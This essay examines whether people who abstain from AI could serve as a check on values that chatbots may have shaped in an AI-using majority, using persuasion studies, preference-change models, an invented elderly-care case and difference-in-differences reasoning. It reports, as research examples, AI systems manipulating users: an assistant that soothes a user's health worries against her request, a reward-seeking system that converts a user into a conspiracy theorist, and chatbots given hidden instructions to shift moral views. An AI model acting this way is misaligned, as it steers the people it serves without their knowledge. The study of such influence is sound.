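# Should a Small Group That Abstains from AI Be Able to Check the Values of the Majority That Uses It?

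## The proposal and the terms it needs

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want and value. Developers usually treat human values as fixed. They find out what people prefer, train a system towards those preferences, and then measure how far it still falls short. But if AI has already changed what people prefer, a close match between a system and its users is weak evidence that the system has good values, because the users' values may have shifted towards the system's.

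One possible remedy relies on people who choose not to use AI systems. When they make up a small share of the population, they are called the *abstainers*. Everyone else, whose values AI may have shaped, forms the *AI-using majority*. The proposal is to compare the two groups and let the abstainers' values count, in some form, as a check on decisions based on the majority's values.

### How AI and its users come to confirm each other

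Human values reach a chatbot by two main routes. The first is people's ratings of answers. A developer shows raters two answers to the same request and asks which is better, trains a second model to predict those choices, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with the second model. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes it as arguably the most common approach to alignment. The chatbot picks up the raters' views of what is fair, rude or dangerous without anyone writing them down. The second route is a *values specification*, the document in which a developer states the values and behaviour it trains its models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are examples. A developer that wants the public to accept its product has some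 reason to consult public opinion when it writes its specification.

Chatbots also influence their users. Communications of the ACM quotes a warning that an AI trained on the preferences of a narrow group could pass that group's values on to the people who use it. Some experimental evidence supports this. PsyPost reports that Daniel Karell, a sociologist at Yale, and his colleagues had 1,912 people read short summaries of two historical events. Among other things, they tested the slant that a model picks up from its training text, without being told to persuade. Readers' opinions shifted even though the facts were accurate. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. In another experiment, which The Transmitter describes, biased writing suggestions changed people's attitudes on contested issues,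 mostly without their noticing.

Direct reliance on chatbots is still rare, at least for elections. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of US adults used them for information on the midterms. Of those, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, which comes to about 3% of adults.

Put the two directions together and agreement stops being informative. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a simulation in which every user has a personal assistant. Write $V$ for the user's values and $M$ for the assistant's model of them. At each step the assistant moves its model towards the user,

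$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)M(t) + \lambda V(t),$$

and its influence moves the user by $\alpha\,(M(t)-V(t))$. Here $\lambda$ is the speed at which the assistant learns and $\alpha$ is the strength of its pull. The full model adds the influence of neighbours, random exploration and learning from experience, but these two rules are enough to show the problem. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are small and positive, the gap between $M$ and $V$ shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha-\lambda$ at every step, and both end up at

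$$\frac{\lambda V(0) + \alpha M(0)}{\lambda + \alpha}.$$

If the user starts at 0 and the assistant at 1, then with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ they meet at 0.25, and the assistant has moved most of the distance. If the two values are swapped, they meet at 0.75 because the user has moved further. The final gap is zero in both cases, so a developer who measures only the gap cannot distinguish them.

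In the DeepMind model, $M$ is a record of the user's own past, so the pull keeps people where they were rather than steering them somewhere new. The arithmetic is the same if $M(0)$ comes from training instead. The simulation also produces what Tomašev and colleagues call trust traps. How much people use the assistant depends only on the gap, so they keep using it heavily while they and the assistant both drift away from what circumstances call for. Qiu and colleagues study a related loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). The DeepMind model's rules are assumptions, and the size of $\alpha$ for real users is still unknown.

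Every simulated person in that model has an assistant, so nobody in it could serve as an outside reference. Palmer's *We used to hoard pre-nuclear steel* describes an analogy for such a reference. Makers of radiation-sensitive instruments salvage steel from ships that sank before 1945, because nuclear tests contaminated steel made later. Similarly, someone is now cataloguing human-made content from before generative AI. Unlike an archive, living abstainers can answer questions that nobody had thought of when the archive closed. They might supply a *counterfactual baseline*, an estimate of what people would have valued if they had not used AI.

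### How many people do not use AI, and why

Non-users are currently a large group. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) reports that 51% of US adults never use a chatbot, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. The share is 34% among people under 30 and 77% among those aged 65 and over. In 2025, 33% of EU residents aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), so about two-thirds had not. Across the 38 OECD countries, Trindade Pereira and Dumitru (2026) report that more than a third of people used it that year. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가*, cites a South Korean government survey in which 55.5% did not use it.

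So in most of these places, the "AI-using majority" is still a forecast. The trend points that way. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of users rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, though Pew changed the wording of its question in between. But 67% of American non-users think they are unlikely to start within a year.

"Does not use" covers several different situations. Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons, and 60% named lack of interest as a major one, 54% privacy, 45% distrust of the answers' accuracy and 29% not knowing how. Eurostat reports one main reason per person, and there 64% felt no need, 14% were unsure how to use the tools, 9% had not heard of them and only 7% named privacy or security. The different format probably explains much of the gap on privacy. Pew's list included neither refusal on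 principle nor lack of a device or connection, so we cannot tell from the American figures how many people abstain in the strict sense.

Smaller studies come closer to making this distinction. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian survey, 40.5% of non-users did not know of chatbots or could not operate them, and 59.5% preferred not to use them or saw no point. Among the French academics in *Digital self-Efficacy as a foundation for a generative AI usage framework* (2026), the larger group of non-users lacked knowledge, time or training, while others stayed away deliberately, some out of indifference and some on ethical or ideological grounds. Plain refusal is easiest to see among the queer artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), whose median answers were that they never use generative AI and that they dislike it. As this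 group illustrates, abstainers may also differ from users in many ways besides their use of AI.

The proposal concerns people who choose not to use AI. People who have no internet connection or have never heard of a chatbot may be just as unexposed to AI, and so just as useful for a comparison, but it would be odd to call their situation a stance.

People who abstain from chatbots can still encounter AI output. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Even if all of the 49% who use chatbots read these summaries, at least 11% of adults read them without using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of non-users. Sam Kahn, who defends his boycott in Persuasion's *My Intelligence Isn't Artificial, Thanks*, admits to using machine translation, predictive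 text and, occasionally, AI answers about his health.

### Earlier proposals to insulate deliberation

The closest precursor is "Decoupling deliberation from competition", a 2021 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He uses "deliberation" for the ways people work out what they want, such as thinking, learning, talking and resolving disagreements, and "competition" for activities such as making money, campaigning, advertising and war. Competition rewards whichever beliefs spread or win, and Christiano feared that AI would speed it up until it derailed deliberation. Because a general pause in competition is a lot to ask, he proposed separating the two. In his example, Alice and Bob each leave the competing to an AI system that earns money and keeps its owner safe, while they think at their own pace. If the systems are competent and aligned, the conclusions Alice and Bob reach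 should depend little on the competition around them.

Christiano conceded that this scheme doesn't handle persuasion well. Talking to other people is a large part of deliberation, but it is also how people manipulate each other. As partial solutions, he suggested without much confidence that people could deliberate apart for a long time before meeting again, or form communities with rules against manipulation.

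The abstainer proposal uses insulation for a different purpose than Christiano did. He wanted to protect everyone's deliberation, and he gave no insulated group a say over the rest. In the abstainer proposal, only a few people are insulated, and they serve as a test of the majority who remain exposed. One of Christiano's worries still applies. Competition tends to weed out communities with bad habits of thought, and an insulated community loses that discipline. Wei Dai, replying to Christiano's essay, wondered whether more than a handful of people know how to deliberate well without such pressure.

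There appears to be no published design that gives abstainers a formal role. A 2023 essay in The Conversation argued for "AI-free sanctuaries", which would keep AI out of certain areas of life but give nobody a check on decisions elsewhere. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* is closer to a diagnostic test. Its researchers randomly assigned over 4,000 Americans to discuss a policy topic with one of six AI models, or to discuss travel as a control. They judged the models' influence against the opinion changes of 2,460 people in four deliberative polls, in which a representative sample studies and debates an issue. Their standard was good deliberation rather than the absence of AI.

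### Three roles and two questions

Any such design needs a *signal*, which is information from the abstainers about their values in a form that others can act on, such as a survey result or a written opinion. A *check* is any procedure that lets people use the signal to question, slow or stop a decision that rests on majority values.

The weakest check is *diagnostic use*, where the signal can only start an inquiry into whether AI has distorted majority values. In an *advisory role*, the abstainers have a right to be heard, and perhaps to receive an answer, while the majority decides. A *veto-like check* lets the abstainers delay a decision, raise the majority it needs, or block it.

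Whether the abstainers are right is a separate question from whether anyone may give them a say over other people. A neighbour may know better than the parents how to bring up a child and still have no right to decide, while an eighteen-year-old has a vote whether or not her opinions are sound. Abstaining could even make people less likely to be right. Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu argue in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* that people who ignore AI lose the ability to think critically about it and become easier to manipulate.

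Having a say also raises issues of *legitimacy* and *political equality*. A procedure is legitimate if it gives people reason to accept its decisions even when they disagree with them. Political equality is the principle that no adult's judgment counts for more than another's in common decisions. A veto for a twentieth of the population plainly affects political equality, while an inquiry triggered by a survey result hardly does.

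### An invented case: AI companions in elderly care

A hypothetical country has 95 million AI users and 5 million abstainers. Its people disagree about whether it is acceptable to leave an elderly parent mainly in the care of an AI companion. Pollsters ask the same people this question twice, five years apart.

| Group | Size | Support at the start | Support after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 95 million | 30% (28.5 million) | 55% (52.25 million) |
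| Abstainers | 5 million | 20% (1 million) | 25% (1.25 million) |
| Whole country | 100 million | 29.5% | 53.5% |

A developer must now decide whether its values specification should let its model recommend such care. A national majority approves, but support rose by 25 points among users and by 5 among abstainers, and the users' AI systems may have contributed to the difference. If the developer permits the recommendation, the model can make it to a very large number of users, and the next poll may well show more support. Users' support may also have grown simply because they learned something, for instance that the companions do the job well.

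The abstainers cannot settle the matter by ordinary voting. Were all 5 million of them opposed, national support would still stand at 52.25%.

### The argument in four premises

The case for giving them something more than their votes runs as follows.

1. AI influence can weaken the authority of majority values. It does so when it is *undue influence*, a cause of value change, such as deception or hidden steering, that gives others less reason to defer to the resulting values. Plenty of change is not of this kind. The criteria in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, exclude the user who reflects on an AI's view, works it into her own thinking and feels that the result is authentically hers.
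2. Abstainers can reveal that influence. In the example, the 20-point difference between the two groups' shifts would have to tell us something about what AI did to the users.
3. The abstainers' independence gives their judgment extra weight. This goes beyond treating them as a measuring instrument: their 25% would be some evidence about whether the practice is acceptable.
4. All this justifies a public role for the abstainers.

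Someone can accept only part of this argument. Diagnostic use requires only the claims that AI can distort values and that abstainers can help show it, plus a modest conclusion about who should investigate. Someone who thinks the abstainers' moral judgment is no better than anyone else's could support it. An advisory role probably requires giving their judgment some extra weight, or another reason to hear them ahead of other minorities of the same size. A power to block requires all four premises, with the last strong enough to answer the 52.25 million users who said yes.

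## When AI influence weakens the authority of what people value

The first premise contains three claims: AI use changes what people value, some of this change results from undue influence, and values formed that way have less authority to guide shared decisions. Experiments can do much to settle the first claim. The other two depend on what makes an influence undue, a question philosophers debated long before chatbots existed.

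### How far AI moves opinions and values

Most experiments measure opinions on single issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the studies of attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, and its effect was 4.6 points larger than that of elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues in advance. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated their policies again. Among these participants, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect,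 initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable.

The AI systems in those conversations had instructions to persuade. AI can also shift opinions through tools that people use for other purposes. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search pages. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to the summary's stance than did those who saw none. Some abstainers read such summaries too, so their views may also be affected.

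Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) studied the biased writing suggestions mentioned in the previous section in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an assistant suggested slanted completions. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting by felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' views shifted towards the assistant's position by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to the news aggregator Particle.news (*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*). Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift (Digital Watch, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*). An earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch, with more than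 1,500 participants, had found a similar effect (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

Two studies tested something closer to values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, ratings that started above 5 fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and were 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings that started below 5, which only 26 people gave, rose from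 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67.

Teng and colleagues say that the effect strengthened over time, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot pushed in the same direction, so this drift could have contributed to the effect. The control scenarios started near the middle on average, so they give little indication of how large the drift was. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Still, the study measured 53 people's ratings of particular acts, which is narrower than the term "moral values" suggests.

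*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) does measure values in the psychologist's sense, using Shalom Schwartz's circle of basic values. The personal side of the circle contains values that focus on oneself, such as achievement, and the social side contains values that focus on other people and society. All four groups began on the social side. After the second of three phases, the three groups that had talked with a language model had moved to the personal side. By the third phase, the shift had disappeared.

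Single conversations tell us little about what happens when AI systems also learn from the people they have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI system and $N-1$ people who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps gathering evidence of her own. The AI pools everyone's beliefs, giving each a weight $\lambda_1$, and broadcasts the result, to which people give a weight $\lambda_2$. But the broadcast already contains their own opinions. They take it for independent evidence and so count the same evidence twice, and then the AI learns from the double-counted beliefs. If

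$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

this recycled confidence grows faster than fresh evidence comes in, and the group becomes ever surer of a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The people in this model never talk to each other or check facts, and the model needs a correct answer for them to miss, which not everyone believes exists for values.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 language-model agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the agents' own views. On all four topics, the agents ended up clustered near one extreme. This shows that the mechanism can work among language models instructed to trust an authority, but it is weak evidence about people.

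To study people, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. This variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at each of three model updates. A sudden bend at an update is some evidence that the update caused it, because most other influences change gradually. But when they followed the most active 1% of users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant loss of variety after updates, though all six pointed that way. They acknowledge that they could not rule out every other cause and do not know why the drops occur. People may also raise fewer moral topics with a chatbot without changing their moral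 views.

So AI can change opinions on particular questions, and a small part of the change can last for months. There is much less evidence about broader values. The pollsters in the invented case ask about only one practice, so a change of opinion on that question would be enough. But AI users there moved 20 points further than abstainers. If each persuasive conversation leaves a lasting change of just under 2 points, it would take about ten conversations to produce that difference, and their effects would have to add up in full. None of these experiments followed people through years of ordinary use, so we don't know whether the effects add up this way.

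### Three people who come to accept AI care

Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Mei live in the invented country. Five years ago they disapproved of leaving an elderly parent mainly in the care of an AI companion, and now they approve. Ruth asked a chatbot about the companions and got accurate information, such as how quickly they notice a fall. Daniel used a writing assistant to email his sisters about their mother, and its suggestions all leaned towards AI care. Mei has talked to a companion of her own every evening for a year. She has grown attached to it and thinks her father should have one too.

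Most people would say that Ruth learned something, but would worry about Daniel. A criterion of undue influence should account for this difference and help us decide what to think about Mei.

The difference between the two cases seems to be that Ruth's chatbot would have told her if the companions often missed falls, while Daniel's assistant would have favoured the companions regardless. Deception may not explain this difference. Nobody lied to Ruth, and perhaps nobody lied to Daniel either, since a slanted assistant can suggest only true sentences and leave out the rest. We could count selective omission as deception, but any answer to Ruth's question also leaves something out.

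People are bad at noticing this difference in themselves. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Ruth did learn something, but her feeling of having learned is poor evidence that she did.

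AI influence may also weaken the authority of what people value when it bypasses their reasons. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation. It draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. It also cites the view that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. Daniel fits this description fairly well. According to Digital Watch, slanted suggestions moved participants more than ready-made arguments did, so the arguments alone probably don't explain the effect.

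The writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026), however, accepted only ideas they agreed with, although they were choosing among ideas that an opinionated assistant had suggested. If Daniel is like them, he did use his judgment, but someone else had chosen his options. Mei is harder to classify. No argument changed her mind, but the same is true of many people who come to trust a nurse, and we don't usually say that the nurse bypassed their reasons.

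We could also explain to each of them how they came to their view and ask whether they accept that process. Ruth would probably have no objection. Daniel might be angry, or he might say that the assistant put into words what he already half believed. He could also resent the assistant and still approve of AI care, since warnings did not prevent the shift in the experiments. Mei would gladly accept the process, but partly because of her attachment.

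There is a different concern when one source influences everyone. *Playing with the dials of belief* imagines a provider making its assistants more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. This could leave some communities less angry about policing while anger about taxation stayed much the same. People outside the major providers know little about how the providers choose such settings. The concern applies even to Ruth's case. If millions of people learn the same true facts from the same chatbot, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had each looked into the matter separately. That is a reason to give less weight to the number of people who agree, but Ruth's own view is as well founded as before.

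The most useful of these criteria is whether the influence would have changed if the facts had been different. The influence on Ruth passes this test, but the influence on Daniel fails it. For Mei, the answer depends on whether the companion's makers designed it to deepen her attachment regardless of whether that was good for her.

### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers have discussed cases like Mei's as *adaptive preferences*. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster started from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In his sense, a preference is adaptive if it adjusts to what a person can get through a process she is unaware of. Elster contrasted this with learning and with deliberately training oneself to want less. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option becomes available, while a preference based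 on experience does not. If someone offered Mei an affordable human carer for her father and she accepted at once, her approval of the companion was probably adaptive.

Elster's account best fits cases where AI changes people's options, for instance if care homes dismiss staff because AI companions are cheaper. Daniel had the same options throughout, so the account fits him poorly.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum thought that Elster's account condemned too much, since children who give up the wish to fly like birds are none the worse for it. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she discussed Indian women who had come to regard violence or malnutrition as normal, and judged what they had lost by a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and affiliation with other people. On this approach, how Mei came to her view matters less than whether her father still has real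 access to human company. But someone has to write the list, and people in the invented country disagree about how important human company is in old age.

Neither philosopher concluded that people with adaptive preferences should lose political rights. Nussbaum wanted constitutions to guarantee the capabilities and leave people free not to use them.

### Carroll and colleagues' model of changing preferences

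Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function. In a state $s_t$, the system takes an action $a_t$, arrives in a new state and collects a reward, and it tries to make the total as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action now influences both the world and the person,

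$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),$$

and the reward $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ depends on which version of the person is judging.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but he would rate it at +100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so over that period it scores higher by converting him than by doing nothing. No policy is best by both his original preferences, under which the system should never show him such material, and his new ones, under which it always should.

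We cannot determine from the mathematics which Bob to listen to. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same structure can make the influence look desirable. Ruth's numbers could match Daniel's both before and after they change their minds.

They compare eight notions of alignment, each of which gives a different answer to the question of whose evaluation counts.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
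|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Changing her can pay, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence succeeds if she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock her into her old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as she would have developed without the system | It gives up on improving on that development and can still reward unwanted influence |
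| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A version that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could come about | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

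ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a policy $\pi$ only if every possible version of the person expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy can beat for one version of the person without being worse for another version. This rules out converting Bob. It could also rule out answering Ruth truthfully, because Ruth five years ago disapproved of where the answer would lead. The permissive notions have the opposite fault, since they let one version of a person approve what happens to the others. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings similar to final reward, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

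The dilemma arises even when the system is assumed to know all of a person's possible preferences and how they change, so better measurement would not remove it. The natural shifts and constrained reward objectives also require a baseline showing how preferences would change without the AI's influence, which abstainers might supply.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model. They accept that AI will influence preferences and try to set limits. Their system may pursue a person's estimated well-being only if it keeps conflict between her short-term wants and deeper values low, leaves her with a life that her later self endorses, does not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences, and keeps her options open when it is unsure what she wants. They also limit the total influence,

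$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between her expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline $\pi_0$, and $B$ is the permitted total. A separate limit applies to each step.

These limits sort the three people imperfectly. The limit on speed could catch Ruth if she changed her mind quickly on good evidence, and Daniel's assistant could pass if its true but one-sided suggestions produced only a small shift. Mei's later self endorses the result. Kanwal and Tran describe their constraints as normative choices and leave the limits and the baseline open. They suggest that the right baseline for education might be a human tutor rather than no intervention.

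### Whether such values should count for less

A person's approval of AI care can count in a common decision as evidence that the practice is acceptable, or as a vote. Undue influence weakens the evidence. If Daniel would have come to approve of the companions however badly they performed, a developer can learn very little about them from his approval. Elections still count the votes of people won over by misleading advertisements, and no official asks voters how they reached their opinions. But a developer that consults a poll before writing its values specification is not holding an election, and it has good reason to ask where the opinions came from.

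In the invented case, a modest amount of steering would be enough to create the majority. National support stands at 53.5 million, and 23.75 million more AI users approve than did five years earlier. If slightly more than 3.5 million of these additional supporters, or about 15%, would still disapprove without undue influence, there would be no majority. Whether people under such influence could validly consent to a check on themselves is a separate question about authority.

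### Objections to the premise

Every value has causes. Parents, schools, churches and newspapers shaped the abstainers' values too, and a belief can be true whatever its origin, so a value can't be dismissed just because AI caused it. One can still argue that people's approval of AI care is weak evidence of its merits if the influence behind that approval would have produced it whether or not the care was good. But the same standard then applies to everyone, and an abstainer whose opposition comes from a newspaper that would have attacked the companions regardless is in Daniel's position.

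People may also endorse their new values, and overruling them can seem arrogant, but manipulation can produce endorsement too. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health until she is content with eating badly. If her contentment were enough to make this legitimate, manipulation would become more legitimate the more thoroughly it worked. Endorsement should count for more when someone knows how her view came about, has heard the other side and has spent time away from the source. Time away seems especially useful because much of the effect of a conversation fades within months. Daniel could easily try this, but Mei would have to give up her companion for a while and might reasonably refuse.

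The strongest objection to the abstainers' position is that AI may help people see moral truths. People who refused to read the testimony of former slaves avoided the abolitionists' influence, but this made them worse judges of slavery. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed. But the evidence so far doesn't show that AI persuasion favours the truth. In the Hong Kong experiment, the chatbot made people stricter or more lenient depending on its instructions. In the British experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. So if AI changed someone's mind, that is little evidence either way about whether she is now right. If most new supporters of AI care are like Ruth, the abstainers are the ones who have something to learn.

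## What a difference between abstainers and AI users can show

The second premise is that abstainers can reveal how AI has changed everyone else's values. To test it, we need to know what AI users would have valued without AI. Nobody can observe this, because nobody can both use AI and do without it over the same five years.

"Without AI" can mean that one person did not use AI while everyone around her did, or that nobody used it. In the first case, Ruth could still have changed her mind if her sister had asked the chatbot and told her the answer. Abstainers live among AI users, so at best they can show us what happens in the first case. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model of changing preferences defines influence by comparison with an AI that does nothing, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say in practice what "doing nothing" would be.

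### A baseline for recommender systems

Recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show people, raise a simpler version of this problem. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that before releasing a recommender, designers should predict how it will change people's preferences. The crudest baseline for judging those changes is what people preferred at the start, which makes every later change suspicious, even those that happen for ordinary reasons. Ideally, the baseline would be how someone's preferences would develop if she could see and digest all the available content herself. Nobody can do this, so they instead use a recommender that shows items at random, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

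They then take the items that people choose under the real recommender and score them twice, first by the preferences people have developed under it and then by the preferences they would have developed under the random one. If $x_t$ is the item chosen at time $t$, the distance between the two is

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{real}}-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{natural}}\right],$$

where $u_t$ stands for the person's preferences at that time. A large $D$ means that people like what they get mostly because the recommender has changed them.

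In a simulation, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' changed preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. Its users were content with material they would otherwise have slightly disliked. When the researchers penalised the recommender for moving people away from their initial and natural preferences, the scores were 5.28 and 4.57. The penalty narrowed the gap between the scores from 8.58 to 0.71 but reduced engagement by almost a third.

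The researchers simulated the users in this experiment and wrote the rules by which the users' preferences changed. They present a large distance only as a reason to investigate a recommender, because some departures from the baseline may be harmless. The method is also hard to apply to chatbots. People can still watch randomly selected videos, but a chatbot that gave random answers would be useless, so we need another way to estimate what its users would have come to think.

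### The elderly-care example by difference in differences

In the second poll of the hypothetical country, support for AI care was 30 points higher among users than among abstainers (55% against 25%). Ten of those points were already there in the first poll (30% against 20%), so AI use between the polls can't explain them. The other 20 are candidates for AI influence. Economists call this method *difference in differences*, because it subtracts one group's change from the other's:

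$$(55-30)-(25-20)=20.$$

Without those 20 points, 35% of users would approve, which is 33.25 million people. Adding the 1.25 million approving abstainers gives 34.5 million, or 34.5% of the country. The national majority of 53.5% becomes a minority of about a third. (If many people already used AI before the first poll, it may have produced some of the original ten points too, and the subtraction would hide this.)

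The result depends on the assumption of *parallel trends*. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent econometric work, describes this as assuming that the two groups would on average have evolved in parallel if one of them had not received the treatment. Here the treatment is AI use, so we have to assume that users' support would also have risen by 5 points without it. Support may start at different levels in the two groups, but it must change by the same amount. Earlier polls could make this more plausible, for instance if support in the same two groups had moved together for a decade before chatbots existed, but they couldn't prove it, because the assumption is about something that didn't happen.

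Whether two trends are parallel depends on the scale used to measure them. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that two groups' wages can move in parallel while the logarithms of their wages do not. The abstainers' support rose by 5 points, which was a quarter of its starting level. If users' support had also risen by a quarter without AI, it would have reached 37.5%, leaving only 17.5 points to attribute to AI. The table shows how different assumptions change the estimate.

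| Assumed change without AI | Users' support | Points due to AI | National support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users rise by 5 points, as abstainers did | 35% | 20 | 34.5% |
| Users rise by a quarter, as abstainers did | 37.5% | 17.5 | 36.9% |
| Users rise by 10 points, twice as much as abstainers did | 40% | 15 | 39.25% |
| Both groups rise by only 2 points | 32% | 23 | 31.5% |

None of these rows shows a majority. For half the country to approve without AI, users' support would have had to rise by more than 21 points, over four times the rise among abstainers. So a fairly large error in the assumption would make the estimate of 20 points wrong but wouldn't change the conclusion that AI use created the majority.

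### Why the two groups may not move in parallel

People's reasons for abstaining may affect how their opinions develop. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) shows that, if we know nothing about how people's hidden reasons lead them to choose a treatment, the parallel trends assumption requires those reasons to be unrelated, on average, to how people would have changed without it. That is hard to believe here, because someone who distrusts AI will probably avoid chatbots and also be slow to accept AI companions, however good the companions become. Users would then have warmed to the companions faster than abstainers even if they had never used chatbots, as in the third row of the table. Some people may also have given up chatbots because they disapproved of AI care. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) warns that the assumption is likely to fail when people's choices depend on their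 own past outcomes, which here are their past opinions. The comparison would be more trustworthy for a question that has nothing to do with AI, such as inheritance tax.

Abstainers also encounter AI-shaped culture, because their relatives, doctors and newspapers may all use AI. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) uses a stricter version of the assumption, that the groups must move in parallel when nobody is exposed to the treatment, even indirectly. If AI-shaped culture caused three of the abstainers' five points, as in the last row of the table, the simple calculation understates AI's effect. Economists try to solve this by finding people whom the treatment has not reached at all. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) calls them "clean controls". There would be few of them in a country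 where 95% of people use AI. Exposure could also have the opposite effect, if abstainers harden their views because they dislike the culture around them.

Finally, abstainers' values can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a newspaper that many abstainers read campaigns against the companions, and support among abstainers falls to 15% instead of rising to 25%. The calculation now attributes 30 points to AI, although AI's effect has not changed. This is especially likely in a small, close-knit group, because one event can change most members' views at once.

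### People who leave the abstainers

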